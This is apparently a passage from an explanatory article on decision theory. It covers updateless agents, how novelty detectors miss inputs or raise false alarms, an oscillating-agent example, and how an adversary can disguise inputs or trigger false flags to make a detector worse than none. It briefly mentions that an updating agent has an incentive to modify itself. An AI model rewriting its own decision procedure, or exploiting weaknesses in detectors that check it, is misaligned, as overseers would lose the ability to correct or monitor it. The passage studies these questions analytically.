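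Another worry is that any agent that updates has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't. In 2024 Demski replied that nobody had proved updateless agents would remain updateless. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results in *Understanding Trust* (2025) on when several kinds of updateless agent would keep their properties over time.

### Misses, false alarms and manipulated flags

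Open-mindedness helps only after a discovery, and if the detector misses a novel input, that discovery may never happen. The old policy then stays in force, as it would for 60 of the 100 novel inputs in the first detector example.

An alarm can also fail because it tests for the wrong kind of surprise. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent chooses repeatedly between left and right and considers two models. In one, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the other these figures are reversed. In reality both succeed 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, its 50% success rate favours the model in which left is better, so it switches. The same then happens with left, and the agent keeps switching for ever.

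Every individual result is possible under both models, so an alarm for impossible events would never go off. An alarm that checked the whole record would go off, because neither model allows both actions to succeed only half the time.

A false alarm wastes a deferral or a search, but it does more harm if it makes the agent abandon a sound commitment. Under the open-minded rule, a flag alone can't do this, because the agent changes its prior only when it thinks of a specific new possibility. A search prompted by a false alarm may still turn up a hypothesis tailored to the data, like the rival coin theory that fitted 20 tosses perfectly. The agent can partly guard against this by asking what prior the hypothesis should have had before it saw the data.

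An adversary can make an unreliable detector worse than none. In the earlier case, 1% of inputs are novel and ignoring flags leads to a loss of 1,000. If an adversary disguises every novel input so that the detector misses it, deferring on flagged inputs raises the loss to 1,495, because the agent still bears the full 1,000 and also defers on false alarms. If the adversary instead causes false alarms on 20% of known inputs, the same policy leads to a loss of 2,620. A flag then raises the probability of novelty to only 2%, so the agent should ignore it, though the adversary may have intended that.

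How much a flag should change a policy therefore depends partly on who can trigger it. If Alice swerved at every flag, an ordinary opponent could win just by looking unfamiliar. To prevent this, she could let a flag delay a commitment she has not yet made, but revise an existing one only when she has a specific hypothesis with a high enough prior. She would still crash if she met a stubborn opponent and did not think of the right hypothesis in time.
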